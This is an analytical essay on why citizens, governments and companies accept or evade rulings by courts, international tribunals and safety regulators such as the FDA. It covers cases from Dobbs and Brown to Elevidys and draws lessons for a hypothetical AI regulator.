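Older courts seem to be better at turning satisfaction with their rulings into lasting support. Gibson, Caldeira and Baird (1998), in *On the Legitimacy of National High Courts*, found this pattern when they compared attitudes to high courts in eighteen countries, many of which had only recently created theirs. They had surveys from only one period, so they compared courts of different ages instead of following each court over time. People tended to credit courts for decisions they liked more than they blamed them for decisions they disliked. Older courts had probably built up support by pleasing one group after another over the decades. However, most old courts are in long-established democracies, whose stability could explain part of the difference.

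An institution can be decades old and still lack public support. For *Changes in the legitimacy of the European Court of Justice*, Gibson and Caldeira (1998) interviewed the same Europeans in 1992 and 1993, when the court was about forty years old. They found that it had no surplus of legitimacy to draw on, and they doubted that the dispute at the time over the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, fully explained the shortfall. A new AI regulator would be unfamiliar to the public, and it might have to make its most contested decision in its first year.

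Democratic values are another likely source. In Gibson's 2023 survey, the strongest predictor of support for the Court was support for the rule of law, measured by responses to statements such as that it might sometimes be better to ignore the law and solve a problem immediately. People with the strongest support for the rule of law scored 0.34 higher on the 0 to 1 index of support for the Court than those with the weakest, after controlling for about twenty other characteristics. Adding the rule of law and two related values to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 26 to 44 per cent. However, a single survey cannot show which attitude came first, and people who lose faith in a court may also become more willing to bend the law.

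Positivity theory, which Gibson and Caldeira developed with colleagues, explains how a controversy can leave a court's support intact or even strengthen it. A disputed ruling draws people's attention to a court they normally ignore. News coverage then shows them judges in robes, a temple-like building, and deferential lawyers. These symbols remind people that courts are supposed to differ from politicians, which leads those who were already loyal to judge the ruling more kindly. The theory arose from research on *Bush v. Gore*, the ruling that settled the 2000 presidential election. Gibson and Caldeira later applied it to Samuel Alito's nomination to the Court in *Confirmation politics and the legitimacy of the U.S. Supreme Court*. They interviewed a national panel of people more than once to test whether earlier commitment to the Court shaped people's views on whether the Senate should confirm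 him.

### Experiments on unwelcome decisions

To show that loyalty to an institution leads people to accept its decisions, researchers have to study people who dislike those decisions. Gibson, Caldeira and Spence did this in *Why Do People Accept Public Policies They Oppose?* (2005), an experiment inside a national survey. They concluded that people accept an unwelcome decision more readily when they regard the institution that made it as legitimate.

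Gibson, Lodge and Woodson (2014), in *Legitimacy, Losing, But Accepting*, tried to identify the mechanism. Their experiment, with a nationally representative sample, tested whether seeing a robe, a gavel and the court building changed how people responded to a Supreme Court decision they disliked. Among people who knew little about the Court beforehand, the symbols strengthened the link between loyalty to the Court and acceptance of the decision. People who had seen the symbols could be just as unhappy with the decision, but their unhappiness no longer predicted support for an effort to reverse it.

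An AI regulator has no equivalent symbols. It might have to rely on fair procedure instead, and researchers disagree about how much that helps. In 1989, Gibson analysed a survey about a Supreme Court ruling that would let an unpopular political group demonstrate, and concluded that the perceived fairness of the Court's procedures did not influence whether people accepted the ruling. Tyler and Rasinski reanalysed the same data in *Procedural Justice, Institutional Legitimacy, and the Acceptance of Unpopular U.S. Supreme Court Decisions*. They allowed for the indirect effect in Tyler's theory, where perceived fairness increases legitimacy and legitimacy increases acceptance, and found that views about procedure did matter. The disagreement is about the order of causes, because the data would look much the same if people first became loyal and then assumed that the procedure must be fair.

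### Whether loyalty depends on agreement

Critics suspect that apparent loyalty to an institution often reflects past agreement with its decisions. Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston made this case about the Supreme Court in 2013. They found that people who saw the Court as ideologically distant from themselves considered it much less legitimate. Earlier researchers had inferred that ideology did not matter, because liberals and conservatives supported the Court about equally. Bartels and Johnston pointed out that Americans disagreed about whether the Court was liberal or conservative. Conservatives who thought it was liberal and liberals who thought it was conservative were both unhappy with it, so comparing the average support of the two groups hid the effect. In an experiment, they also found that disliking a single decision led people to see the Court as less legitimate.

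Gibson and Michael Nelson replied in 2015 with new survey data in which the relationship was much weaker. The labels "liberal" and "conservative" may be part of the problem, because people can disagree with a ruling without connecting it to either.

Dino Christenson and David Glick had stronger evidence of change because they interviewed the same people before and after the Supreme Court's 2012 ruling on President Barack Obama's health care law. Chief Justice John Roberts cast the deciding vote to uphold it. People who felt ideologically closer to the Court after the ruling came to see it as more legitimate, while those who felt further away came to see it as less legitimate. Respondents who learned of reports that Roberts had changed his vote for political reasons also came to see the Court as less legitimate. Because these gains and losses offset each other, the national average could remain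 steady while many people changed their minds.

This helps explain why both camps could find evidence for their position. Average support for a court could stay stable because the public has a deep reservoir of goodwill toward it, or because its rulings alternately please and disappoint two groups of similar size. To tell these explanations apart, researchers needed a ruling that most of the country opposed.

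### The Dobbs ruling

In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (June 2022), the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion it had recognised in *Roe v. Wade* (1973). Gibson surveyed Americans the following month and found that 62 per cent disapproved of the ruling, according to his university (WashU, 2022). The share who would do away with the Court rose by seven points, to 19 per cent.

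Gibson compared five surveys by counting the people who gave no supportive answer to any of his three questions. In the three surveys between July 2020 and March 2021, these people made up about 30 per cent of the public. The supplement to his article breaks the figures down by party, and the table shows those who identified as Democrats or Republicans but not as "strong" partisans.

| Survey | All respondents with no supportive answer | Democrats | Republicans |
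|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ruling | About 30% | 37.5% | 29.2% |
| July 2022 | 45.0% | 58.0% | 43.4% |
| February 2023 | 40.7% | 56.0% | 23.2% |

The improvement of about four points by February 2023 is small enough to be chance, and Gibson concludes that the loss persisted. Still, about 59 per cent of Americans gave the Court at least one supportive answer more than seven months after a ruling that most of them opposed. The party figures come from small groups, but it is puzzling that Republicans also became much less supportive in July 2022, although their party had wanted *Roe* overturned for decades.

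Gibson also asked whether *Dobbs* still affected loyalty to the Court separately from people's general satisfaction with it. He expects memories of most decisions to fade into an overall impression, so he says an effect lingers only if opinions about the particular ruling still predict diffuse support after accounting for that impression. The evidence was weak by this strict test. In the simplest version of his 2023 analysis, people who had heard a lot about *Dobbs* and strongly approved of it scored 0.23 higher on the index than equally informed people who strongly disapproved, a gap of nearly one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ). The effect depended on how much people had heard, but this dependence was only about a third as strong as in 2022. The dependence was barely significant once Gibson included satisfaction with the Court, and no longer significant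 after he added party and ideology.

Each survey had different respondents, so the results cannot show which individuals changed. Only 4.4 per cent of the people originally selected for the 2023 survey's panel and sample completed the interview, although weighting corrects for some of the resulting imbalance.

Matthew Levendusky and colleagues did follow individuals in *Has the Supreme Court become just another political branch?* (2024). They conducted eight rounds of interviews in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, with about 1,200 eligible voters in each state, from the 2020 election campaign to 2023. They also used 18 national surveys going back to 2005. According to *‘Politicians in Robes’* (2024), a summary from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which led the research, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the Court fell from 68 per cent in 2019 to 46 per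 cent in 2022. For most of the two decades, party was only weakly related to views of the Court's legitimacy. Democrats and Republicans diverged in 2022 and were still divided in 2023.

The research teams differ most over whether democratic values will restore the lost support. Gibson sees signs that they will, because those values were closely linked to loyalty to the Court in 2023, at least as closely as in 2020. Levendusky and colleagues found that neither democratic values nor knowledge of the Court protects it as they once did. A result in Gibson's supplement partly reconciles the two views. Among people who strongly approved of *Dobbs*, the three democratic values explained 42 per cent of the variation in support for the Court, but among those who strongly disapproved they explained only 19 per cent. Democratic values therefore seem to sustain loyalty least among people who disliked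 the decision, whose loyalty a court most needs to keep.

*Dobbs* may not be the only cause of the Court's loss of support. *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward?* cites research showing that the Court was close to the average American in 2020 and more conservative than most Americans a year later, after Amy Coney Barrett replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg. But Gibson's surveys of December 2020 and March 2021, both taken after Barrett joined, found no general loss of support. The timing suggests that the abortion ruling, or the group of conservative rulings issued that month, mattered more than the appointment. An experiment in *The U.S. Supreme Court's Legitimacy* (Gibson, 2024) fits this reading. People readily changed their evaluation of the Court's performance when they learned of a new decision, but their loyalty changed only in what may be extraordinary circumstances.

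### Support since 2023

Later figures show no clear recovery. In July 2025, Gallup found that 39 per cent of Americans approved of how the Court was doing its job, its first result below 40 per cent. About three-quarters of Republicans approved, compared with about one in nine Democrats. Approval measures specific support, so this poll alone does not show that more people would weaken or abolish the Court.

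The 2024 western survey comes closer to measuring loyalty. Two years after *Dobbs*, respondents in *A Single Case, Lasting Consequences* averaged 4.7 on a seven-point scale of how much the ruling upset them. The survey covered five states at a single time and used different questions from Gibson's, so its results cannot be added to his series. They suggest, however, that anger about one decision can last for years. The evidence that diffuse support remained lower is firm for the first seven or eight months and much weaker after that.

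When approval of a court splits by party, strong support from one party can keep the court's average national approval respectable even if it has lost the support of most of the people it rules against. An AI regulator could have the same problem, despite good overall ratings, if attitudes to AI regulation divided along party lines.

### From stated acceptance to behaviour

Most of this research measures what people say. A Supreme Court ruling often gives ordinary citizens nothing to obey, and "accepting" it means only not supporting an effort to reverse or ignore it. Survey respondents give up nothing by saying they accept it, but users of a blocked AI model would have to decide whether to stop using it.

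It is possible to estimate how much a loss of loyalty should reduce acceptance. Let *s* be the share of a ruling's opponents who have some diffuse support, *a* the proportion of these people who accept the ruling, and *b* the proportion who accept it among opponents with no such support. The number who accept it out of every 100 opponents is then:

100 × [s × a + (1 − s) × b]

The Democrats in Gibson's surveys can stand in for opponents of *Dobbs*. The share who gave at least one supportive answer fell from 62.5 per cent before the ruling to 44 per cent in February 2023. The acceptance rates in the table below are illustrative assumptions, because none of the surveys measured whether these Democrats accepted the decision.

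| Accept, with some diffuse support | Accept, with none | Total accepting per 100, at the earlier level of support | Total accepting per 100, at the 2023 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 59 | 53 |
| 80% | 20% | 58 | 46 |
| 100% | 0% | 63 | 44 |

Even after a large fall in loyalty, only six fewer of every 100 opponents accept a ruling if many disloyal people would accept it anyway, perhaps because they see no use in resisting. The drop is three times as large if loyalty is people's only reason to accept it. The effect of diffuse support therefore depends on the other motives for obedience, such as penalties and habit, which vary by institution.

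Opponents' responses to *Dobbs* fell somewhere between acceptance and refusal. Many used lawful politics. In August 2022, 59 per cent of voters in conservative Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. Others avoided the effects of the new state bans by travelling to states where abortion was legal or by getting pills through online consultations. The Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, estimated that clinicians provided just over a million abortions in 2023, about 10 per cent more than in 2020. People who travelled or got pills online were mostly avoiding state laws, not an order of the Court, which had left the matter to the states. But their behaviour shows that large numbers of people can escape the consequences of a court's decision even when the public accepts its authority.

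Some earlier evidence concerns officials who had to change their practices. In the early 1960s the Supreme Court ruled against official prayers and Bible readings in state schools. The political scientist Robert Birkby then surveyed school superintendents in Tennessee, where state law required daily Bible reading. Of the 121 districts that replied, 70 were still following the state law, and only one had ended all Bible reading and devotional exercises. Birkby did not measure the superintendents' loyalty to the Court, so his survey cannot show how much that loyalty influenced them. But the superintendents answered to school boards and parents who mostly wanted the readings to continue.

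## Why governments obey bodies that cannot force them

A national government has even more room to disobey a court than the Tennessee school superintendents had, since it controls the police and the budget. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that judges have only their judgment, and need the executive's help even to put their decisions into effect. Elected governments nevertheless obey most rulings against them. Political scientists often explain this by a chain of expectations:

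1. A court or other body rules against the government.
2. If the government disobeys, the winning side, journalists or opposition parties tell the public.
3. Enough citizens punish the government, by voting against it or by protesting.
4. The government expects this punishment and obeys to avoid it.

When the threat of punishment by voters works, the government obeys and there is no punishment to observe. Researchers therefore learn most from governments that disobeyed and from experiments that ask voters how they would react to disobedience.

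### Citizens as enforcers

No single voter can punish a government, so each has to judge whether enough others will join in. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem. Suppose two groups of citizens can remove a ruler only by acting together. The ruler takes property from one group and leaves the other alone, or gives it a share. Resisting is risky for the favoured group, and it has little reason to do so unless it expects the victims to help it in turn one day. If it stays passive, the victims give in because they cannot succeed alone.

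The groups can escape this trap by agreeing on what the ruler may not do and treating a breach against either of them as a reason for both to resist. Officials then respect the limits out of self-interest, which is why Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing. In one of his examples, King James II of England alienated the Tories, who had supported the crown against the Whigs, and the two parties joined to remove him in 1688. They then wrote down limits on the monarchy that both were willing to defend.

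A court ruling can help citizens coordinate in the same way. People who disagree about what a constitution means can still agree that the court has decided, and can all see when the government ignores it. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) extends the idea to legal order in general, where ordinary people do much of the punishing. For rulings on AI to work this way, compliance would need to be equally easy to see. Outsiders can tell whether a ministry has switched off a model, but few could tell whether it has sufficiently reduced the model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

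### Support and visibility

*The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (Vanberg, 2005) studies the Federal Constitutional Court and the German parliament. Vanberg argues that politicians who dislike a ruling can evade it when they write the law meant to implement it, but refrain if the public supports the court and would notice the evasion. Both conditions are necessary because voters punish evasion only if they see it and object to it. A later dissertation by Sternberg names the same two conditions and argues that some courts lack the public support they need.

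The idea fits an inequality like the one for companies, with angry voters in place of fines. A government complies when

G < e × s × C

In this model, a government obeys a ruling when its expected loss from defiance, e × s × C, exceeds its gain, G. Here e is the chance that the public finds out, s is the share of voters who would punish defiance, and C is the government's loss if all voters did. Suppose G is 10, e is 0.5 and C is 60. If 40 per cent of voters would punish defiance, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 60 = 12, and the government complies. If only 30 per cent would, the expected loss is 9, and it defies the ruling.

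The same numbers show how much support a body needs at different levels of visibility:

| Chance of exposure | Share of voters who must be willing to punish |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | More than 17% |
| 0.5 | More than 33% |
| 0.25 | More than 67% |
| 0.1 | No share is large enough |

In the formula, each extra angry voter deters the government by the same amount. Weingast's account suggests instead that critics have no effect until enough of them act together.

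Vanberg's examples show each factor failing. In 1995 Germany's constitutional court struck down a Bavarian rule that required a crucifix in every state elementary classroom. The ruling was widely known, but much of Bavaria opposed it. More than 30,000 people protested in Munich, and a campaign collected over 700,000 signatures. The Bavarian parliament then passed a rule that still required a cross in every classroom and told head teachers to seek a compromise if parents objected. A Swiss newspaper concluded that almost nothing had changed in the schools.

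In two other cases, few voters were likely to notice the evasion. The German court ruled in 1992 that the state could not pay the same fixed subsidy to every party above a low minimum of votes. Two years later parliament gave every party an extra 0.30 marks for each of its first five million votes, worth up to 1.5 million marks. Several constitutional lawyers considered this much the same as the banned subsidy. The parties that would normally expose a government's evasion stood to gain from this one, although fifteen Social Democrats refused to vote for it. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress could not veto agencies' decisions without passing a law. By 1992 Congress had put such vetoes into more than 200 new statutes, usually by requiring a committee's approval.

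All three legislatures circumvented the ruling instead of openly defying it. A ministry could do the same with a blocked AI model by buying a slightly altered version under another name. A blocking body would need access to government systems to detect this, and permission to publish its findings, which would be hard to get for military or intelligence uses.

Governments also have reasons to obey that do not depend on voters. The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson argued in 2003 that parties which expect to lose power one day accept a court's limits so that the same limits will bind their opponents. A government may also value a court because it can use the court against others. Vanberg describes how Russia's regional governments routinely ignored the country's Constitutional Court until 2001, when President Vladimir Putin pushed through a law with deadlines for compliance. The law provided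 penalties for regional governments but exempted federal institutions.

### Choosing when to rule

Judges can make the same calculation as politicians, and a court that expects defiance may avoid giving an order. The classic example is *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). William Marbury asked the US Supreme Court to make President Thomas Jefferson's administration hand over his commission as a justice of the peace, which the previous president had signed. Jefferson's officials would probably have ignored such an order. Chief Justice John Marshall declared that Marbury had a right to the commission, but that the law allowing him to bring the case directly to the Supreme Court was unconstitutional. Jefferson's administration won and had no order to disobey, and the ruling established the Court's power to annul federal laws, which it did not use again for 54 years.

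A court can also delay a decision. In 1956, soon after its rulings against segregated schools, the Supreme Court declined to decide a challenge to Virginia's ban on interracial marriage, and it did not strike the ban down until 1967. A court can instead leave the remedy vague. Vanberg and the political scientist Jeffrey Staton argued in 2008 that vague orders help judges hide likely defiance, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether the government has disobeyed. Vagueness protects the court from a visible defeat but makes it easier for the government to do nothing.

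German data suggest that such caution is systematic. *Signalling non-compliance threats* examines the court's review of federal laws adopted between 1977 and 2015, and finds that judges were less likely to strike down a policy when lawmakers had gone ahead despite advice against it. The paper's explanation is that lawmakers who take this legal risk show how much they want the policy, and so how likely they are to resist a ruling against it. But lawmakers may ignore advice mainly when it is weak, in which case the judges might just agree with them.

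Some courts try to make defiance more visible. Staton (2010) describes how Mexican Supreme Court judges used public relations to make their work more transparent and build legitimacy. He warns that these aims can conflict, because transparency may also reveal judges making political compromises. *Give them the word, they sharpen the sword* (Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend, 2021) examines how courts manage visibility through press releases and the wording of their opinions.

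Publicising disobedience might also backfire by making it seem normal. Three survey experiments summarised by PoliSciData tested this by showing respondents an estimate of how often Colombian officials ignore court orders that protect individual rights. Respondents widely regarded the rate as highly unacceptable, so publicity at least did not make them indifferent.

A high compliance rate is weak evidence of a body's power, because a court that practices strategic restraint, issuing only the orders its government will accept, could report perfect compliance. Such restraint would be a bigger problem for an AI body, because a developer may be ready to deploy a dangerous model before the body has enough support to block it.

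### Resistance to school desegregation

In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the Supreme Court ruled that racially segregated state schools were unconstitutional. A second ruling a year later set no deadline and told local authorities to proceed "with all deliberate speed". About a hundred Southern members of Congress signed a declaration against the decision, and Virginia closed some schools to avoid integrating them. In September 1957, Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Dwight Eisenhower took control of the Guard and sent in army paratroopers, who escorted the students inside.

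The following year Faubus closed the city's high schools, and Arkansas voters re-elected him. The case shows that s in the inequality has to be a net figure, the share of voters who would punish defiance minus the share who would reward it. If 40 per cent would punish and 15 per cent would reward, the net share in the earlier example is 0.25 and the expected penalty for defiance falls from 12 to 7.5, too low to secure compliance. When more voters would reward than punish, publicity makes defiance more attractive. Southern states also prevented most black citizens from voting, so the people with the strongest reason to punish defiance had little power to do it.

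Ten years after *Brown*, only about 1 per cent of black children in the eleven Southern states attended school with white children. By 1972–73 about 91 per cent did. Gerald Rosenberg, who compiled these figures in *The Hollow Hope* (1991), mainly credits Congress and the executive. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 let officials withhold federal money from segregated schools, and Congress greatly increased that funding a year later. His critics reply that the Court's stricter rulings from 1968 also forced districts to act, and that *Brown* may have helped create the movement behind the Act. On either view, the order in *Brown* desegregated few Southern schools until a more powerful institution supported it. An AI agency whose order met similar resistance from a state government would also need the support of a president or legislature.

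### US court orders in 2025 and 2026

Counts of how often President Donald Trump's second administration has defied American courts depend on what qualifies as defiance. In July 2025, The Washington Post identified defiance, delay or manipulation of rulings in 57 of 165 lawsuits that the administration had lost, according to NationofChange's *Trump administration defies one in three court orders, undermining rule of law* (2025). The Associated Press applied a stricter test, counting only cases where a district judge ruled that officials were violating an order. *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026) reports at least 31 such lawsuits in the administration's first fifteen months, about one in eight of those in which courts had blocked its actions. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in the full term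 of any other recent administration.

Officials eventually backed down in about a third of the 31 lawsuits. In 15 of them, a higher court allowed the policy, limited what the judge could do about the violation, or both. A conservative lawyer told Thanawala that the administration was "generally complying, appealing and winning". Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in a dissent that her colleagues were rewarding noncompliance. Both descriptions fit these figures, because a government that disobeys a weak ruling may win on appeal. But a party normally has to obey an order until a higher court suspends it, so winning later does not excuse the breach.

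The totals for individual immigration cases are much higher. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* (2025), in an introduction updated in June 2026, reports at least 740 cases of noncompliance among petitions from detained immigrants, in addition to 34 other cases. Some of these breaches probably reflect disorder more than defiance. Such petitions rose from 66 in January 2025 to 6,621 a year later, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Judge Condemns ICE Over ‘Unimaginable’ Failures*. In December 2026 a Trump-appointed judge found that officials had deported a man despite his order, but accepted that they had not meant to violate it and did not hold them in contempt. Another Trump appointee held the administration in contempt in September, after it deported a 19-year-old asylum seeker for a second time in breach of three orders,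 according to Raw Story's *Trump's own appointee holds his admin in contempt* (2026).

According to an article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, nobody keeps a coordinated public record of these immigration violations, and some came to light only because the government admitted them. Exposure is therefore far from certain, even when a judge has put the order in writing.

Exposure quickly led the government to act on a court order in October 2026. A judge had ordered it on a Sunday to stop broadcasting political advertisements paid for with public money, but commercial tracking data showed that two of them ran almost 400 times that evening. The Justice Department apologised the next day and blamed a delay in reading an email, and officials told their contractor to stop, according to Common Dreams' *Trump DOJ Apologizes After Taxpayer-Funded Propaganda Ads Defy Judge's Order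 to Stop*. If that explanation is true, the case is better evidence that monitoring corrects mistakes than that it deters defiance.

The Trump administration has often avoided the effect of a ruling without violating the ruling itself. After the Supreme Court struck down Trump's sweeping tariffs in February 2026, he used other laws to restore duties on imports from about 60 countries, according to Head Topics' *Trump administration uses legal jujitsu to outmaneuver courts and win policy goals*. The article also reports that workers demolished the East Wing of the White House in three days, and that the new ballroom was 65 per cent complete, by the government's account, when the dispute reached the Supreme Court. A government could rush an AI deployment in the same way, so that thousands of officials depend on a model before anyone can rule on it.

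### Whether voters punish defiance

In September 2025, 84 per cent of Americans polled by Marquette Law School said that a president must obey a Supreme Court ruling, including more than three-quarters of each party's supporters. States United's *Americans Continue to Agree* found that Republicans were more willing to say this about the Supreme Court than about courts in general, which may help explain why the Trump administration resisted district judges more openly than it resisted the Supreme Court. However, 55 per cent of Marquette's respondents thought the Supreme Court was going out of its way to avoid rulings that Trump might refuse to obey.

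Experiments suggest that party loyalty weakens public support for obeying court decisions. *Executives Strike Back* (Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming, 2024) found that people became more supportive of noncompliance after reading that a president or governor from their own party was threatening to ignore future Supreme Court decisions. Participants were also more likely to vote for a candidate who ignored a decision that had harmed their party.

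Driscoll and Nelson (2023), in *Are courts "different?"*, compared how people respond to attacks on a court and on an agency, which is more like an AI regulator. They told 1,586 Americans about an imaginary senator who proposed a bill to stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases about LGBT pupils in state schools, to stop the Department of Education from regulating the same matter, or to rename a post office. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the senator averaged 0.52 for the post office bill, about 0.45 for the attack on the department and about 0.39 for the attack on the Court.

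The extra penalty for attacking the Court rather than the department was 0.10 when the senator belonged to the other party, but only 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero, when the senator belonged to the respondent's own party. Driscoll and Nelson found no advantage for the Court over the department when they looked only at whether people would vote for the senator. The bills proposed to take away powers lawfully, not to disobey an order, and views about LGBT rights may have affected the answers. Still, the results give an AI agency little reason to expect voters to defend it against a politician they like.

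Evidence from abroad is more mixed. In 2017 Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the re-election of President Uhuru Kenyatta. He criticised the judges but accepted a new election, which he won, and the Court upheld the result. Bartels, Horowitz and Kramon (2021) interviewed a national panel before and after the second election and found that support for judicial power shifted along party lines. Commitment to democratic principles did not soften this backlash, though support for judicial power remained moderately high on the losing side. Driscoll and Krehbiel (2025), in *The Efficacy of Judicial Review*, conclude that courts can restrain executives as long as the public sees the courts as independent. An AI oversight body that seemed to serve one party, or one company's competitors, would lose this advantage.

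### International courts and tribunals

An international body has no single electorate to support it. When it rules against a government, the only voters who can remove that government are often the ones who most dislike the ruling.

Britain's ban on prisoner voting tested whether a government would obey a court that could not force it to. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for John Hirst, a convicted killer, that banning all convicted prisoners in custody from voting violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The ban was popular, and in 2011 the House of Commons voted 234 to 22 to keep it. The Court repeated its finding in later cases but refused to award the prisoners compensation, so disobedience cost Britain little money.

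In 2017 the British government offered to let prisoners on temporary release vote, which it expected to affect up to 100 people at a time. The committee of European governments that supervises compliance accepted this and closed the case in 2018, thirteen years after the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's ban on prisoner voting. Britain carried out most of the Court's other judgments, so the case shows the limits of the Court's authority on an unusually unpopular issue. If an international AI body ordered a country to withdraw a national company's popular model, ministers might likewise gain votes by resisting. The body would need allies inside the country, such as domestic courts or businesses that depend on access to foreign markets.

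The World Trade Organization relies less on voters and more on exporters to get governments to comply. If a government loses a trade dispute and does not comply, the winner can get permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. Exporters hurt by the tariffs then have a reason to press their own government to obey. An international AI body could copy this by letting its members restrict a defiant country's access to chips or markets. Small countries would gain less from this power, because their restrictions would hardly hurt a large economy.

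This system was vulnerable because every WTO member government had to agree to each appointment to its Appellate Body, which had seven members, three of whom heard each appeal. The United States complained that the judges had created obligations that governments never accepted, and from 2017 it blocked all new appointments. In December 2019 the Appellate Body was left with too few members to hear new appeals. A government that loses the first round can now prevent the ruling from taking effect by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The European Union and other members set up a substitute in 2020, but it binds only governments that choose to join, and the United States has not.

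The United States did not have to defy any rulings to achieve this. An international AI body could reduce the risk by keeping members in office until their successors take over, and by making its initial decisions binding when nobody is available to hear an appeal. These rules would not stop a powerful state from leaving, and the states that host frontier developers would lose the least by doing so.

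## How safety regulators earn and lose deference

Companies obey national safety regulators more reliably than governments obey international tribunals. A drug company that has spent years developing a medicine will normally accept a refusal from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), although the president can dismiss the agency's head at will. *Regulating by Repute*, a law review essay, explains that this is surprising because industries can capture their regulators, regulators have no competitors to keep them efficient, and legal procedure can nearly halt their work. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that the FDA's reputation has been both the main source of its power and a limit on it.

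### Carpenter's theory of reputation

An agency's reputation is what its audiences believe about it. The FDA's audiences include drug companies, doctors, scientists, patients, journalists and members of Congress. Issues in Science and Technology's *Drug Kingpin*, a review of the book, lists the four qualities on which they judge an agency:

- Performance: whether it gets its decisions right.
- Technical skill: whether it has the knowledge and methods to get them right.
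- Procedure: whether it follows the steps that law and science prescribe.
- Moral purpose: whether it shows compassion for the people it affects and resists improper influence.

An agency can rarely satisfy everyone on all four. When it quickly approves a drug for a fatal disease, patients may find the decision compassionate while scientists think the agency skipped steps.

In an earlier book on US federal departments, *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter argued that agencies gain freedom from politicians when many different groups value their work and believe that no other organisation could do it. A politician who overrules such an agency offends all these groups and has no substitute to offer them. An AI regulator would be easy to replace if developers' own tests, or those of a private evaluation firm, seemed as good.

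Carpenter distinguishes three kinds of power that a good reputation supports. Directive power lets an agency order a company to do something. Gatekeeping power lets it decide which products reach the market. Conceptual power lets it shape the terms and methods that others in the field use. Gatekeeping power also gives a company that will need approval for its next product a reason to cooperate with the agency's other requests.

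### From thalidomide to control of the market

In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans. In response, Congress passed a law the next year requiring companies to give the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Companies could then sell the drug unless the agency objected within 60 days.

In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety evidence incomplete and kept asking for more. Each request restarted the 60-day review period, and the company complained to her superiors. Then a British report linked the drug to nerve damage, and Kelsey asked whether it was safe during pregnancy. In November 1961, the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to severe limb defects in babies. The drug harmed more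 than 10,000 children worldwide.

Few Americans knew about Kelsey's decision until The Washington Post reported it in July 1962. President John F. Kennedy gave her a medal the following month. In October, Congress replaced the notification rule with a licensing rule and also required companies to show that a drug worked. The agency established the sequence of trial phases that drug researchers still use, an example of conceptual power.

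Luck contributed to this success. Kelsey's first objections had nothing to do with birth defects, and a less persistent reviewer could have let the 60 days run out. Richardson-Merrell had also given the drug to more than a thousand American doctors for supposed trials, and the FDA later counted 17 affected children in the United States. But the harm in Europe showed the public unusually clearly what the agency had prevented.

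### Why harmful approvals cost more than delays

When the FDA approves a harmful drug, journalists can name the victims and ask who signed the approval, but people who die while it delays a good drug are usually recorded as victims of their disease. The agency can also end a delay at any time by approving the drug, while withdrawing a drug means admitting a mistake.

A simple model shows how this affects decisions. Let *p* be the chance that a drug is harmful, *H* the damage to the agency's reputation if it approves a harmful drug, and *D* the damage if it delays a good one. An agency that cares only about its reputation approves when

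p × H < (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p < D / (D + H)

If an agency considers approving a harmful drug and rejecting a good one equally bad, it approves any drug that is more likely to be good than harmful. If it considers a harmful approval nine times as bad, it approves only when the chance of harm is below 10 per cent. This model leaves out patients' gains and losses, so an agency that followed it could block drugs that would save more lives than they took.

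Organised patients can raise *D* by making delays visible. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency expanded access over the following years. Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases with more media coverage and wealthier advocacy groups. His data cannot fully separate political pressure from medical urgency, since a disease may attract attention because it is serious.

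### Elevidys, July 2025

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles. The FDA approved it in 2023 and extended the approval in 2024, when a senior official overruled the agency's reviewers. In June 2025 the manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk, after two of them died of liver failure.

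On Friday 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, after a third patient had died of liver failure in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy for another disease. According to the FDA's announcement, the company refused, and the agency suspended trials of several related therapies the same day. In a letter to patients, Sarepta (2025) said that it first heard about the request from news reports and that the agency contacted it only later that afternoon. The company argued that there was no new safety information about patients who could walk and that the choice belonged to families and their doctors.

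On Monday 21 July Sarepta gave way and said it would pause all US shipments of Elevidys from the close of business the next day. Its chief executive said the pause was necessary to maintain a productive relationship with the FDA. The company still needed the agency to agree new safety wording for the product and to let its trials restart, and the FDA could have tried to suspend the product's licence. Sarepta's share price had also fallen sharply. In its statement, the company did not concede that the FDA was right about patients who could walk.

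According to Bloomberg Government's *FDA's Prasad Exits Following Political Backlash Over Sarepta* (2025), the FDA then faced an outcry that it had overstepped, and the activist Laura Loomer and the former senator Rick Santorum campaigned against Vinay Prasad, who led the division responsible. On Monday 28 July the FDA recommended that Sarepta resume shipments to patients who could walk, having concluded that the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil was unrelated to the therapy. BioSpace's *FDA Does 180 on Sarepta, Freeing DMD Gene Therapy for Ambulatory Patients* points out that the agency reached this conclusion barely one business day after announcing an investigation. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* notes that the agency did not address the three deaths behind its original request.

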